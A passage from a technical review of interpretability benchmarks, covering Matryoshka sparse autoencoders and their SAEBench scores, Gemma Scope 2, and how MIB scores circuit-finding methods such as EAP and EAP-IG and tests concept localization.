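| ReLU | Uses the basic setup, with a constant penalty on total strength |

### How the Matryoshka SAE works

The design takes its name from Russian nesting dolls. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, put the latents in a fixed order and require the first part of the dictionary to reconstruct the activation without help from the rest. Their main version has 65,536 latents and five nested dictionaries, made up of the first 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536 latents. Training works as follows:

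1. The encoder computes the strength of every latent, and BatchTopK decides which ones stay active.
2. The decoder reconstructs the activation from the first 2,048 latents alone, and the software records the squared error.
3. The decoder adds the contribution of the next 4,096 latents, and the software records the error again.
4. This continues until the reconstruction includes the whole dictionary.
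5. The software adds up the five errors and adjusts the SAE to reduce the total.

If $M$ is the set of dictionary sizes and $\hat{x}_m$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ latents, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m \in M} \lVert x - \hat{x}_m \rVert_2^2$$

plus a small standard term that discourages latents from going permanently silent. The first 2,048 latents affect all five errors, so they have to be useful on a wide range of text. The last group affects only one error and can specialize.

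This changes the incentive for feature absorption. Suppose the activation at the token "short" is the sum of two perpendicular directions of length 1, one for "starts with S" and one for everything else about the word. For simplicity, suppose also that the SAE has only two nested dictionaries, with the "starts with S" latent in the smaller one and the "short" latent only in the larger one.

| | Error, small dictionary | Error, full dictionary | Sum |
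|---|---|---|---|
| "Short" carries both directions and "starts with S" stays silent | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Both latents fire | 1 | 0 | 1 |

An ordinary SAE is trained only on the error of the full dictionary. The two solutions have the same error there, so training favors absorption, which uses one fewer latent. Under the Matryoshka loss, absorption doubles the total error, but only when the two latents are in different groups. If they were in the same group, every reconstruction would include both or neither, and training would favor absorption as it does in an ordinary SAE.

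Bussmann and colleagues first tested the idea on artificial data with 20 features arranged in a tree, in which a child feature never occurs without its parent. In an ordinary SAE, the parent latent did not activate when one of its children was active. The Matryoshka SAE kept the parents active and recovered the true directions almost exactly.

The same thing happened in a small language model trained on children's stories. An ordinary SAE with 300 latents had one that fired on female words, including "she", "girl", "Lily" and "Sue". In an ordinary SAE with 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent no longer fired on "Lily", because a separate latent fired on that name instead. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents had separate latents for "Lily" and "Sue", but its general female-word latent still fired on both names.

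### Worse reconstruction, cleaner concepts

On Gemma-2-2B, Bussmann and colleagues compared Matryoshka SAEs with SAEBench's other six designs, using the same training data and SAEBench's own tests. These are their results for 65,536 latents and an L0 of 40:

| | Matryoshka | BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the activations' variance explained | 70% | 72% |
| Absorption rate | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Latents needed per first letter | 1 | 3 |

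The absorption rates probably follow the stricter rule in SAEBench's beta, so they aren't comparable with version 1.0 scores. Even so, the Matryoshka SAE explained two points less variance but had about 90% less absorption. Its extra reconstructions also made training about 50% slower.

Karvonen and colleagues found the same trade-off across the suite. They report that, at an L0 of 40 to 200, Matryoshka SAEs did best on five of the eight metrics: absorption, sparse probing, RAVEL, spurious correlation removal (SCR) and targeted probe perturbation (TPP). On absorption and SCR, they put the margin over other designs at 30 to 40%. The lead is least clear on sparse probing, where they call Matryoshka only "near best" on the project's web page and the scores of all the designs fall within a narrow range.

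The other designs were harder to separate. Below an L0 of 100, their reconstruction curves are clearly distinct, and BatchTopK has the best one. Between 100 and 500, most of the curves converge, and only P-anneal and ReLU remain worse. On the other metrics, Karvonen and colleagues often couldn't tell TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU, Gated and P-anneal apart. Where they could, reconstruction was a poor predictor of which design did better. Gated SAEs, for example, recovered more loss than P-anneal SAEs but consistently had more absorption. SAEBench gives little evidence that these designs' gains in reconstruction carried over to other metrics. The newer designs still improve on the original ReLU design, which did worse than the others on five metrics.

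Adam Karvonen and Neel Nanda co-wrote both the SAEBench paper and the Matryoshka paper, so the two don't provide independent confirmation. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso provide some further support. They tested SAEs on artificial activations, where the true features are known, and found that Matryoshka SAEs matched those features best despite poor reconstruction. But about two-thirds of the features in their data belong to parent-and-child trees, the structure that Matryoshka training is meant to handle. Chanin also later judged SCR and TPP too unreliable to use, so Matryoshka's lead is better supported on absorption and RAVEL than on those two metrics.

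### Why larger dictionaries separated concepts less well

A larger dictionary has room for more concepts, but increasing its size improved some metrics and worsened others. As Karvonen and colleagues went from 4,000 to 65,000 latents, loss recovered and automated interpretability generally rose for every design. Absorption got worse for every design, though only slightly for Matryoshka. SCR, with 20 latents removed, got worse for most designs but generally improved for Matryoshka.

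Karvonen and colleagues suspect that the cause is feature splitting, in which several specific latents replace a general one as the dictionary grows. A small SAE might have one latent for punctuation marks, while a larger one can use separate latents for periods, commas and question marks, each of which includes the general "punctuation" direction. This would explain why the metrics move in opposite directions. A "comma" latent is easy to describe and helps with reconstruction, so those scores improve. But no single latent represents punctuation, so anyone who wants to remove the concept has to find all the separate latents. Splitting also takes up much of the added capacity. Bussmann and colleagues cite an earlier finding that when researchers doubled a dictionary's size, only a third of the larger SAE's latents represented new concepts.

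A simpler explanation for the SCR result is that 20 latents are a much smaller share of 65,000 than of 4,000. Karvonen and colleagues tested this by removing from 5 to 500 latents from SAEs with 16,000 and 65,000 latents. Most designs without nested dictionaries still did worse at the larger size. ReLU SAEs were an exception. They improved with size, as Matryoshka SAEs did, but started from the lowest scores of any design.

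The amount of training could also matter, since every SAE was trained on 500 million tokens and large dictionaries may need more. Checkpoints of two designs with 16,000 latents reached most of their final scores by 50 million tokens. This suggests that 500 million was enough at that size, but doesn't show whether it was enough for SAEs with 65,000 latents.

Karvonen and colleagues found the same pattern in Gemma Scope, a collection of JumpReLU SAEs with up to a million latents that Google had trained separately on Gemma-2-2B and the larger Gemma-2-9B. Wider SAEs again scored better on reconstruction and interpretability but worse on absorption, SCR and TPP.

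### Where the ranking changes

Matryoshka's lead depends on sparsity. Above an L0 of 200, it is often no better than the alternatives, and ReLU SAEs with 65,000 latents have the best scores of all for probing with a single latent. Researchers usually stay between 20 and 200 because earlier work found the most interpretable latents there. Different tasks favor different sparsities:

- Automated interpretability often benefits from a low L0.
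- Sparse probing and SCR sometimes peak at moderate values.
- Reconstruction and absorption improve as L0 rises.
- RAVEL and TPP also improve, and favor values above 400, well outside the usual range.

Karvonen and colleagues suggest that a very sparse SAE has to pack several concepts into each latent, which would hurt disentanglement. An SAE that can use only a few latents might represent a red triangle with one "red triangle" latent instead of separate latents for the color and the shape. They recommend an L0 of 50 to 150 as a compromise. Someone who only wants to change one fact without disturbing others would have reason to use a higher L0.

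The size of the model and the dictionary also matter. Matryoshka's advantage on SCR doesn't appear in Pythia-160M. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that this model may represent professions and demographics too weakly for the test to work, and they base their main comparisons on Gemma-2-2B. Their explanation is plausible, but relying on Gemma-2-2B means that the case for Matryoshka rests largely on one layer of one model. Even on that model, the gains may shrink or vanish with smaller dictionaries. This fits the proposed mechanism, because a dictionary with few latents has less room to split concepts.

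How researchers train an SAE can matter as much as its design. In the December 2024 beta, ReLU SAEs seemed to suffer less from absorption than other designs. Karvonen and colleagues then switched to a newer training recipe from the AI company Anthropic, and ReLU SAEs showed the most absorption of any design. They think the earlier SAEs showed less because training had left many of their latents dead, meaning that they never fired and so couldn't absorb anything.

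### Gemma Scope 2

The largest known use of Matryoshka training is Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), released on December 19, nine months after SAEBench 1.0. It is a collection of SAEs and related tools for every size of Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, and the tools total more than a trillion parameters. The SAEs combine JumpReLU thresholds with a Matryoshka loss, so nested dictionaries don't depend on BatchTopK. Google DeepMind says it used Matryoshka training because it helps SAEs detect more useful concepts and fixes certain flaws of the first Gemma Scope. The announcement doesn't list the flaws, but one is probably absorption, which worsened with size in the first Gemma Scope.

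This choice agrees with SAEBench's results, but the release doesn't test them. In the accompanying technical paper, *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) report reconstruction curves, how often latents fire and automated interpretability results, but no SAEBench scores. They write that there is no consensus on a reliable measure of SAE quality, and they list whether Matryoshka SAEs help resolve feature splitting as an open problem. They do show that latents early in the order fire more often than later ones, as expected if the early ones are more general. The team certainly knew SAEBench's results, since Callum McDougall, Arthur Conmy and Neel Nanda co-wrote both papers.

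Other researchers have built on Matryoshka training. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) cites the SAEBench results as its reason for using the design. *Mind the Tail* (2026) applies the Matryoshka loss to all three of its SAE variants (ReLU, TopK and BatchTopK). It trains them on an image model, so SAEBench's text-based tests don't apply. Researchers have also used the SAEs that Karvonen and colleagues released. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026), for instance, uses the ReLU, TopK and Matryoshka versions to check that its findings don't depend on one way of enforcing sparsity.

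### Later designs that cite SAEBench scores

Since SAEBench, researchers can support a new design with more than reconstruction results. In *OrtSAE*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025) try to reduce absorption by penalizing latents whose directions are too similar. When a "short" latent absorbs "starts with S", its direction moves toward that of the general "starts with S" latent, and the penalty pushes the two apart. Compared with traditional SAEs, they report 65% less absorption, 15% less merging of independent concepts and a 6% improvement on SCR, with similar results on other tasks. As with Matryoshka, the largest gain is on the problem the design targets, and the gain on SCR, which is closer to a practical use, is much smaller.

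How good a new SAE design looks can depend on the choice of probing tasks. *Shaped SAEs* (Noroozi, Puranik and Madhow, 2026) proposes the Matched Filter SAE, which passes the activation through a learned linear transformation and then uses the same direction both to detect a latent and to reconstruct from it. On SAEBench's original sparse probing tasks, it beat the available TopK and Gemma Scope SAEs with 16,000 latents at L0s of about 40 and 80. It was trained on about 29 million tokens, while the final TopK SAEs in the comparison were trained on 300 million. On the newer set of 113 probing datasets, its advantage was only marginal. With 32,000 latents and an L0 of 40, a Matryoshka SAE matched it on those datasets at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and beat it at layer 20. The training data differed between these SAEs, so the comparison is less controlled than SAEBench's own.

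Researchers also choose which of the eight scores to report. *AbsTopK* (2025), which proposes latents that can be negative as well as positive, leaves out automated interpretability because others had questioned its reliability. *Aligned Training* (2026), which presents a method for making latents better and more stable, uses SCR to show that the method's benefits go beyond reconstruction, and reports higher scores than a standard SAE at every sparsity on Pythia-160M. This is weak evidence, because Karvonen and colleagues considered Pythia-160M too small for such tests, and Chanin advised against SCR that same month.

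Most of these comparisons would be easier to judge if they showed how much scores vary between training runs. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) trains each SAE five times from different random seeds and reports the mean and standard deviation. One of its SAEs has a mean single-latent accuracy of 0.765 on the 113 datasets, with a standard deviation of 0.004, and a mean RAVEL score of 0.717, with a standard deviation of 0.009. If other SAEs vary as much, a 0.01 difference in RAVEL score between two designs trained once each may be due to the random seeds.

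## How does MIB score circuits, and which methods find the best ones?

MIB's circuit track compares methods for finding which connections across a whole model carry out a task, whereas SAEBench compares ways of describing the activation at one layer. Mueller and colleagues gave every method the same tasks, models and replacement activations, and tested each method's circuits at many sizes. A gradient-based method called EAP-IG-inputs did best on average, with a clear lead on one of MIB's two scores and a very small lead on the other.

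### Tasks, models and test sets

The track has four tasks. Interpretability researchers had already studied two of them heavily: arithmetic and the Mary and John sentences, known as indirect object identification (IOI). Mueller and colleagues chose the other two, simple multiple-choice questions (MCQA) and school science questions from the AI2 Reasoning Challenge (ARC) dataset, because the field had mostly neglected them. Researchers who test only on IOI may end up with methods that work on little else.

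| Task | Example | What the counterfactual changes | Models scored |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" | A third name replaces the second "John", so the sentence has no single right answer | All four |
| Arithmetic | "The sum of 27 and 64 is:" | The numbers | Llama |
| MCQA | The prompt states that a box is brown, then asks for its color and lists four options | The order of the options or their letters | Qwen, Gemma, Llama |
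| ARC | How does a tiger get its stripes? (four options) | The order of the options or their letters | Gemma (easy questions), Llama (easy and hard) |

The models are GPT-2 small (117 million parameters), Qwen-2.5 (0.5 billion), Gemma-2 (2 billion) and Llama-3.1 (8 billion). Not every model is used for every task, because there is little point in looking for a task's mechanism in a model that can't do the task. GPT-2 small completes 92% of the IOI sentences correctly but answers only 6% of the multiple-choice questions. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) puts the cutoff at about 75% accuracy. Gemma and Qwen are also excluded from arithmetic because they split numbers into separate digits, so an answer can take several tokens. That leaves 11 combinations of model and task, counting easy and hard ARC questions separately. Llama accounts for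 five of them and is the only model used for every task.

Each task has training data for finding circuits, validation data for tuning a method, a public test set, and a private one. Researchers can download the public test set and use it as often as they like. They upload their circuits to an online leaderboard to get a score on the private one. The private IOI sentences use names and objects that don't occur in the public data, so a circuit that works only for particular names should do worse there.

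The datasets differ greatly in size. IOI has 10,000 training sentences and 1,000 in each test set, while MCQA has 110 training questions and 50 in each test set.

MIB's fixed counterfactuals come in eight kinds for IOI, and the circuit track always uses the one in the table.

### Two scores from one curve

MIB starts from faithfulness, which it computes from logits. Let $m$ be the logit of the correct answer minus the logit of the answer that would be correct for the counterfactual. (The paper subtracts in the other order, but the sign cancels.) Then the faithfulness of a circuit $\mathcal{C}$ in a model $\mathcal{N}$ is

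$$f(\mathcal{C}) = \frac{m(\mathcal{C}) - m(\varnothing)}{m(\mathcal{N}) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Here $m(\mathcal{C})$ is the margin when everything outside the circuit takes its counterfactual value, and $m(\varnothing)$ is the margin when everything in the model does.

Suppose the right answer to a multiple-choice question is D, and reordering the options makes it C. On the original question, the full model gives D a higher logit than C, by a margin of 4. With all its components patched, the model produces the output it would give for the reordered question, where C is ahead by 4, so $m(\varnothing) = -4$. A circuit that puts D ahead by 2 has a faithfulness of $(2 + 4)/(4 + 4) = 0.75$. A value of 0 means the circuit recovers none of the difference in margin between the two questions, and 1 means it has the same margin as the full model.

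Faithfulness can also go above 1, because a circuit can leave out the parts of the model that push toward the wrong answer. A score above 1 is good if the aim is to find the parts that help with a task, but not if the aim is to explain everything that affects the outcome. Mueller and colleagues consider both aims legitimate, so they split faithfulness into two scores.

Both scores use the whole curve of faithfulness against circuit size, so a method doesn't gain or lose from where its designers happened to set a cutoff. If $\mathcal{C}_k$ is the method's circuit with a share $k$ of the model's edges, then

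$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(\mathcal{C}_k)\,dk, \qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(\mathcal{C}_k)|\,dk$$

The software measures faithfulness at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to the whole model, and joins the points with straight lines (the trapezoidal rule). CPR, the integrated circuit performance ratio, is the area under this curve, and higher is better. CMD, the integrated circuit-model distance, is the area between the curve and the line where faithfulness is 1, and 0 is best.

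Here are two invented methods, with only four sizes to keep the arithmetic short:

| Method | $k = 0.1$ | $k = 0.2$ | $k = 0.5$ | $k = 1$ | CPR | CMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.83 | **0.07** |
| B | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.0 | **1.20** | 0.30 |

For method A, CPR is the sum of each interval's width times its average faithfulness: $0.1 \times 0.6 + 0.3 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 1.0 = 0.83$. CMD replaces faithfulness with its distance from 1: $0.1 \times 0.4 + 0.3 \times 0.1 + 0 = 0.07$. Method B's circuits outperform the full model, which gives it a better CPR than method A but a worse CMD. A researcher could therefore make either method look better by reporting only one score.

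MIB builds different circuits for the two scores. Most methods give each edge a positive or negative importance, depending on whether it helps or hurts the right answer. For CPR, MIB keeps the edges with the most positive importance, which leaves out the harmful ones. For CMD, it keeps the edges whose importance is largest in absolute value.

### Large circuits dominate the area

Seven of the ten circuit sizes that MIB measures are 10% of the model's edges or smaller, and together they cover only a tenth of the horizontal axis. Half of the axis runs from 50% of the edges to the whole model, which scores 1 by definition. But people can study only small circuits in detail, because half of a language model is not much easier to understand than all of it.

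If a method's circuits recover none of the behavior until they include half the model, and recovery then rises linearly to 1 at the full model, the method gets a CPR of 0.25 and a CMD of 0.75. Random circuits get almost exactly these scores on GPT-2 small and Llama. A CPR of 0.25 is therefore the baseline for a useless method and does not show that the method recovers a quarter of the behavior.

A method can also get a good CMD while failing on small circuits. One that recovers nothing with 5% of the edges and everything with 10% would have a CMD of about 0.07, close to the average of the best methods in MIB. A method with a CMD of 0.03 could still recover nothing at 2% and everything at 5%. Only scores of about 0.01 rule out complete failure at 2%. For someone who needs a small circuit, the faithfulness curve itself is a better guide.

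### Counting nodes, edges and neurons

To put circuits of different kinds on one axis, MIB needs a common measure of size. It counts edges. Including a node costs as much as including all of its outgoing edges. Including only some of a node's neurons (in MIB's sense of single coordinates) costs the corresponding fraction:

$$|\mathcal{C}| = \sum_{(u,v) \in \mathcal{C}} \frac{|N_u \cap N_{\mathcal{C}}|}{|N_u|}$$

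where $N_u$ is the set of neurons in node $u$ and $N_{\mathcal{C}}$ is the set of neurons in the circuit. The software divides the result by the number of edges in the model.

If an attention head has 200 outgoing edges, keeping one edge adds 1 to the size of the circuit. Keeping the whole head adds 200, and keeping half of its neurons adds 100, even if the task needs the head to send information to only one place.

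The rule is strict toward node-level methods, but there is a reason for it. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that most studies keep all of a component's outgoing connections when they test a circuit. This can make the circuit look better than it is, because the component can use connections that the search method never identified. MIB allows this but counts every one of those connections toward the circuit's size.

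### How the methods find circuits

Nearly all the methods give every edge a score and then keep the top-scoring ones. They differ in where the scores come from.

**Exact activation patching (EActP)** patches one edge at a time with its counterfactual value and records how much $m$ changes, which is called the edge's indirect effect. Each edge needs a separate run, and Mueller and colleagues left out anything that took more than a week, so they report EActP results only for GPT-2 small and Qwen.

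**Edge attribution patching (EAP)** estimates all the effects at once using gradients. The gradient of $m$ with respect to a node's input is the rate at which $m$ changes as that input changes. For an edge from $u$ to $v$, the estimate is

$$\widehat{\text{IE}} = (a_u - a'_u) \cdot \frac{\partial m}{\partial a_v}$$

where $a_u$ and $a'_u$ are the output of $u$ on the original and the counterfactual input, and $a_v$ is the input to $v$. In words, it multiplies how much the signal changes by how sensitive the answer is to that signal. The cost doesn't grow with the number of edges. A node-level version, **NAP**, scores neurons instead of edges.

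EAP assumes that the gradient stays the same between a signal's original and counterfactual values. Suppose $m$ rises by 1 for each unit of an edge's signal until the signal reaches 5, and is flat after that. The signal is 10 on the original input and 0 on the counterfactual. Patching it would lower $m$ by 5, but the gradient at 10 is zero, so EAP estimates that the edge has no effect.

**EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG)** reduces this error by averaging the gradient over several points between the two values. With five points, at 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10, the gradient is 1 at two of them and 0 at the rest, which gives an average of 0.4 and an estimated effect of $0.4 \times 10 = 4$. MIB includes two versions, both with five steps:

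- *EAP-IG-inputs* moves gradually from one prompt's input embeddings (the vectors that enter the first layer) to the other's, and lets the network compute everything that follows. It needs a handful of runs for the whole model.
- *EAP-IG-activations* does the interpolation separately at each layer. For the 12 layers of GPT-2 small, that means about 60 runs instead of 5.

**Information flow routes (IFR)** uses neither gradients nor counterfactuals. It scores an edge highly when the sender's output is close to the receiver's input. Suppose the receiver's input is $(3, 1)$, and two nodes contribute $(2, 1)$ and $(1, 0)$. The absolute values in the input add up to 4. The first contribution differs from the input by a total of 1, so it gets $4 - 1 = 3$ points. The second differs by 3 and gets 1 point. After scaling so that each receiver's scores add up to 1, the edges get 0.75 and 0.25. These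 scores measure how much each node contributes to the input, but not whether its contribution matters for the task.

**Uniform gradient sampling (UGS)** learns a mask over the edges by giving each one an adjustable probability of belonging to the circuit. During training, it draws a strength between 0 (fully ablated) and 1 (intact) for every edge at once, and edges with higher probabilities tend to get higher strengths. It then adjusts the probabilities to keep the model's predictions close to the original while leaving as few edges as possible. Unlike the other methods, UGS evaluates many edges together, but it needs too much memory to run on the larger models with an 80 GB graphics card.

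Researchers also have to choose which values to give ablated edges during the search. Mueller and colleagues tried EAP with counterfactual activations, averages, and "optimal" values learned to reduce the model's performance as little as possible. They always tested the finished circuits with counterfactual activations.

### Which methods came out ahead

The table shows averages over the 11 combinations of model and task, calculated from the scores that Mueller and colleagues published for the public test sets. It leaves out EActP, UGS and EAP with optimal values, which have results for only three combinations. The methods use counterfactual activations unless the table lists another kind.

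| Method | Average CMD (lower is better) | Average CPR (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG-inputs | 0.07 | 1.62 |
| EAP | 0.08 | 0.88 |
| EAP-IG-activations | 0.09 | 1.32 |
| EAP, average activations | 0.19 | 0.47 |
| NAP-IG (nodes, integrated gradients) | 0.32 | 0.91 |
| NAP (nodes) | 0.39 | 0.54 |
| IFR | 0.61 | 0.46 |
| Random edges | 0.72 | 0.27 |

Mueller and colleagues conclude that EAP-IG-inputs performs best overall, with several other methods remaining competitive. The averages on both scores support this, but CPR does so much more strongly than CMD. On CPR, EAP-IG-inputs is far ahead of plain EAP, scoring 1.91 to EAP's 0.27 on IOI with Qwen, for example. On CMD, its average lead is less than 0.01, and plain EAP does better on two of Llama's five tasks. Someone who wants to reproduce a model's behavior, and doesn't mind circuits of moderate size, would lose little by using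 plain EAP, which takes less compute.

The highest CPR is 3.70, for EAP-IG-inputs on IOI with Gemma. This means that, averaged over circuit sizes, the circuits recover 3.7 times the full model's margin. They evidently contain parts that favor the right name, but they don't represent the whole model's behavior well. EAP-IG-inputs can also reproduce the model closely on the same task, with a CMD of 0.04, when the software selects edges by the size of their effect and ignores its direction.

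Differences on the multiple-choice questions deserve less weight because the test sets are small. For example, EAP-IG-activations gets a CPR of 1.34 with Llama on the public questions, but Arad and colleagues report 0.79 on the private ones.

EActP and UGS have results for three combinations. Here they are next to EAP-IG-inputs, with CMD and then CPR in each cell:

| Method | IOI, GPT-2 small | IOI, Qwen | MCQA, Qwen |
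|---|---|---|---|
| EActP | 0.02 / 2.28 | 0.49 / 1.19 | 0.36 / 0.92 |
| UGS | 0.03 / 0.96 | 0.03 / 0.98 | 0.20 / 1.18 |
| EAP-IG-inputs | 0.03 / 2.01 | 0.02 / 1.91 | 0.08 / 1.09 |

UGS has CPRs close to 1, as one would expect from a method that tries to match the model and not to outdo it.

EActP has the best scores on GPT-2 small but is far behind on Qwen. This is surprising because EAP only approximates what EActP measures, so EActP ought to be at least as good. Mueller and colleagues offer two explanations. They ran EActP on fewer examples because it is so slow. It also measures the effect of removing one edge while all the others are intact, whereas testing a circuit means removing most of the model's edges at once.

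*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) describes one way this goes wrong. An attention head takes a weighted average of information from different tokens, with weights that add up to 1. Suppose it puts half its weight on each of two tokens that carry the same information. If a researcher blocks one of them, the head puts all its weight on the other, and its output doesn't change. Each token looks irrelevant on its own, although blocking both would remove the information. Edin and colleagues prove that gradients also make such tokens look irrelevant.

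Gradients share this problem, so it can't fully explain why EAP-IG beats EActP. The smaller number of examples probably matters too. EAP-IG-inputs may also have an advantage because moving the input embeddings changes everything in the network together, so its gradients reflect some joint changes that patching one edge at a time would miss.

The node-level methods do badly on CMD because MIB measures a circuit's size by its edges. With 1% of the edges, an edge-level method can pick the most useful connections anywhere in the model, while a node-level method has to include all the connections of a few neurons. On Llama's ARC questions, both node-level methods have a CMD of 0.67 or more, not much better than random edges at 0.74. Mueller and colleagues write that node-level circuits underperform on both scores, but NAP-IG has the highest CPR of any method on the multiple-choice questions with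 Gemma (2.03) and with Llama (1.96).

### A test with a known circuit

CPR and CMD measure what a circuit does, not whether it is the mechanism the model uses. They also can't show that a circuit is complete. If a model has a main route and a backup route to the same answer, a circuit with only the main route can have a faithfulness of 1. Some researchers test for completeness by removing the circuit and checking whether performance collapses, but Mueller and colleagues point out that removing only part of a circuit is often enough to cause a collapse.

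MIB therefore includes a fifth model, built in the style of InterpBench. It is a small transformer with 6 layers of 4 heads, trained to perform IOI using a simplified version of the known circuit. Training took 70 hours on one high-end graphics card. Researchers know which edges belong to this model's circuit, so they can check a method's scores against the right answer.

The measure is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a random edge from the circuit scores higher than a random edge from outside it. A perfect method gets 1, and guessing gets about 0.5.

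| Method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| EAP-IG-activations | 0.81 |
| EAP, average activations | 0.78 |
| EAP, optimal values | 0.77 |
| UGS | 0.74 |
| EAP | 0.73 |
| EAP-IG-inputs | 0.71 |
| IFR | 0.71 |
| NAP-IG | 0.62 |
| Random edges | 0.44 |
| NAP | 0.30 |
| EActP | 0.28 |

This ranking differs from the CMD ranking in several places. EAP-IG-inputs, the best method overall, only ties with IFR, which does badly on CMD. EAP does slightly better with average activations than with counterfactual ones, although average activations more than double its CMD.

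EActP's score of 0.28 is well below chance, so it tends to rank the circuit's edges below the others. Reversing its ranking would give 0.72, about as good as EAP. The low score could occur if many of the circuit's edges have large negative effects, because ranking by signed value would put those edges at the bottom. Using few examples would, on its own, be more likely to move the score toward 0.5.

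The AUROC results come from one small model and one task, so they aren't enough to outweigh the rest of the table. A later experiment with more models of this kind favors EAP-IG. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, ran EAP and EAP-IG on ten of InterpBench's transformers and extracted circuits as large as the built-in ones. They measured how often each circuit gave the same answers as the full model. EAP-IG's circuits averaged at least 99.7% agreement on every task. EAP's averaged over 95% on eight tasks, but 59% and 26% on the other two. However, this experiment also tests behavior, and a circuit can give the right answers without consisting of the right edges.

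### The ablation still affects the score

MIB bases its scores on faithfulness, which Miller and colleagues had criticized a year earlier because it depends on how researchers ablate the rest of the model. Wang and colleagues reported a score of 87% for the IOI circuit, but under some settings it falls below zero, which means the circuit ranks the wrong name above the correct one.

The choice of ablation helps define the task, so Miller and colleagues don't recommend one ablation for every case. Under zero ablation, for example, the IOI circuit has to include the parts that determine that a name should come next, while under mean ablation it only needs the parts that determine which name. They ask researchers to state exactly which ablation they used, and to test a circuit made of edges by ablating edges.

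By convention, MIB scores every circuit using the same counterfactual activations, logit-based measure and range of sizes. Mueller and colleagues prefer counterfactual activations because the model actually produces these values, unlike zeros or random noise. MIB's rankings apply only to its version of each task, and a different counterfactual could change them.

The convention also favors methods that search for circuits the same way MIB tests them. Plain EAP has an average CMD of 0.08 with counterfactual activations and 0.19 with mean activations. Mueller and colleagues expected this because the first setup is closer to the evaluation. The advantage disappears in the model with a known circuit, where scoring doesn't involve ablation. The CMD gap is therefore weak evidence that searching with counterfactuals is better at finding the true mechanism.

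Miller and colleagues also point out that the IOI circuit matches GPT-2 small fairly well on average, but its faithfulness varies widely from one sentence to the next. Very high and very low values partly cancel out in the average, so the researchers recommend reporting the worst cases too. A circuit's CPR and CMD don't measure this spread.

Even a fixed ablation doesn't guarantee that faithfulness picks the better circuit. Geng and colleagues tested this on IOI and three other tasks that language models learned in ordinary training. They ran EAP, EAP-IG and two other search methods 30 times each, and compared pairs of circuits that had the same size and came from the same method. For each pair, they checked whether the circuit with the higher faithfulness on one set of prompts also reproduced the model's answers better on a new set. These are the shares of pairs in which it did worse:

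| What replaced the rest of the model | Pairs ranked the wrong way round |
|---|---|
| Activations from another prompt | 18% |
| Average activations | 28% |
| Zeros | 41% |

Geng and colleagues measured faithfulness here by comparing all the output probabilities. With logit differences, which MIB uses, the figure for activations from another prompt was 16%.

They attribute the wrong rankings to what they call context distortion. A circuit's components receive altered inputs from everything outside it, and one circuit may perform better than another on those inputs for reasons unrelated to how the model normally works. To test this, they took 100 wrongly ranked pairs and restored some of the original signals outside the circuits. For 96 pairs, they found a set of signals that reversed the ranking, and the reversal held on new prompts. They tried up to 50 random sets per pair, so some reversals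 could be due to chance, particularly where the two circuits' scores were already close. In 60 cases, though, restoring about 5% of the groups of outside connections was enough.

Under the ablation most like MIB's, which uses activations from another prompt, the wrongly preferred circuit agreed with the model only one or two percentage points less often, on average, than the better one. Geng and colleagues also judged which circuit was better by running both with activations from another prompt, so their standard is itself a test under ablation. Errors of this size don't undermine MIB's broad findings, such as the large gap between EAP-IG and IFR, but they do matter for small differences, such as the one in CMD between EAP-IG-inputs and plain EAP.

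One response is to use several kinds of score. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit for finding and testing circuits, evaluates each circuit in six ways, including by measuring its faithfulness under different ablations and checking whether the search finds the same circuit again on resampled data.

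## How does MIB test whether a concept has been located?

A circuit shows which connections a task needs, but not what information passes through them. MIB's other track tests claims that a particular part of an activation holds a particular concept, such as the carried 1 in an addition. Researchers submit the part they have found, and the software changes it and checks whether the model's answer changes as predicted.

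Mueller and colleagues compared five baseline methods. Distributed alignment search (DAS), which uses examples to learn where a concept lies, did best. SAE latents did no better than the model's own neurons, even though researchers built SAEs to improve on neurons.

### A guess written as a small program

The test starts with a guess about how the model solves the task. Researchers write the guess down as a causal model, which is a short list of variables with a rule for computing each one. For two-digit addition, they guess that the model uses the method children learn at school. The causal model has a variable for each digit and a carry variable, which is 1 if the ones digits add up to 10 or more and 0 otherwise. For 17 + 25, the ones digits make 12, so the carry is 1. The tens digit is then 1 + 2 + 1 = 4, and the answer is 42.

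A researcher can also set the program's carry to 0 and leave everything else alone, which makes the tens digit 3 and the output 32. If the language model stores a carry in its activations and uses it in the same way, changing it there should also turn 42 into 32. The causal model is a causal abstraction of the network if every such change to one of its variables has the same effect on the output as the matching change inside the network. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, a 2025 paper on whether mechanistic explanations are unique, calls this strategy "what-then-where" because researchers start with an algorithm and then look for it in the network.

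Researchers don't know in advance how the network represents a carry of 0, so they copy the representation from another input. This is called an interchange intervention. For example, they run the model on 30 + 47, which has no carry, and record the values of the features they believe hold the carry. (A feature is one coordinate of the activation, possibly after a featurizer has re-expressed the activation.) They then run the model on 17 + 25, replacing the values of those features with the recorded ones.

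An answer of 32 supports the claim. If the model still answers 42, either the features don't hold the carry or the model doesn't use the carry stored there. If it answers 77, the sum of 30 and 47, the features hold much more than the carry.

This is activation patching, as in the circuit track, except that researchers may replace only part of an activation and the expected answer comes from the causal model.

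### Interchange intervention accuracy

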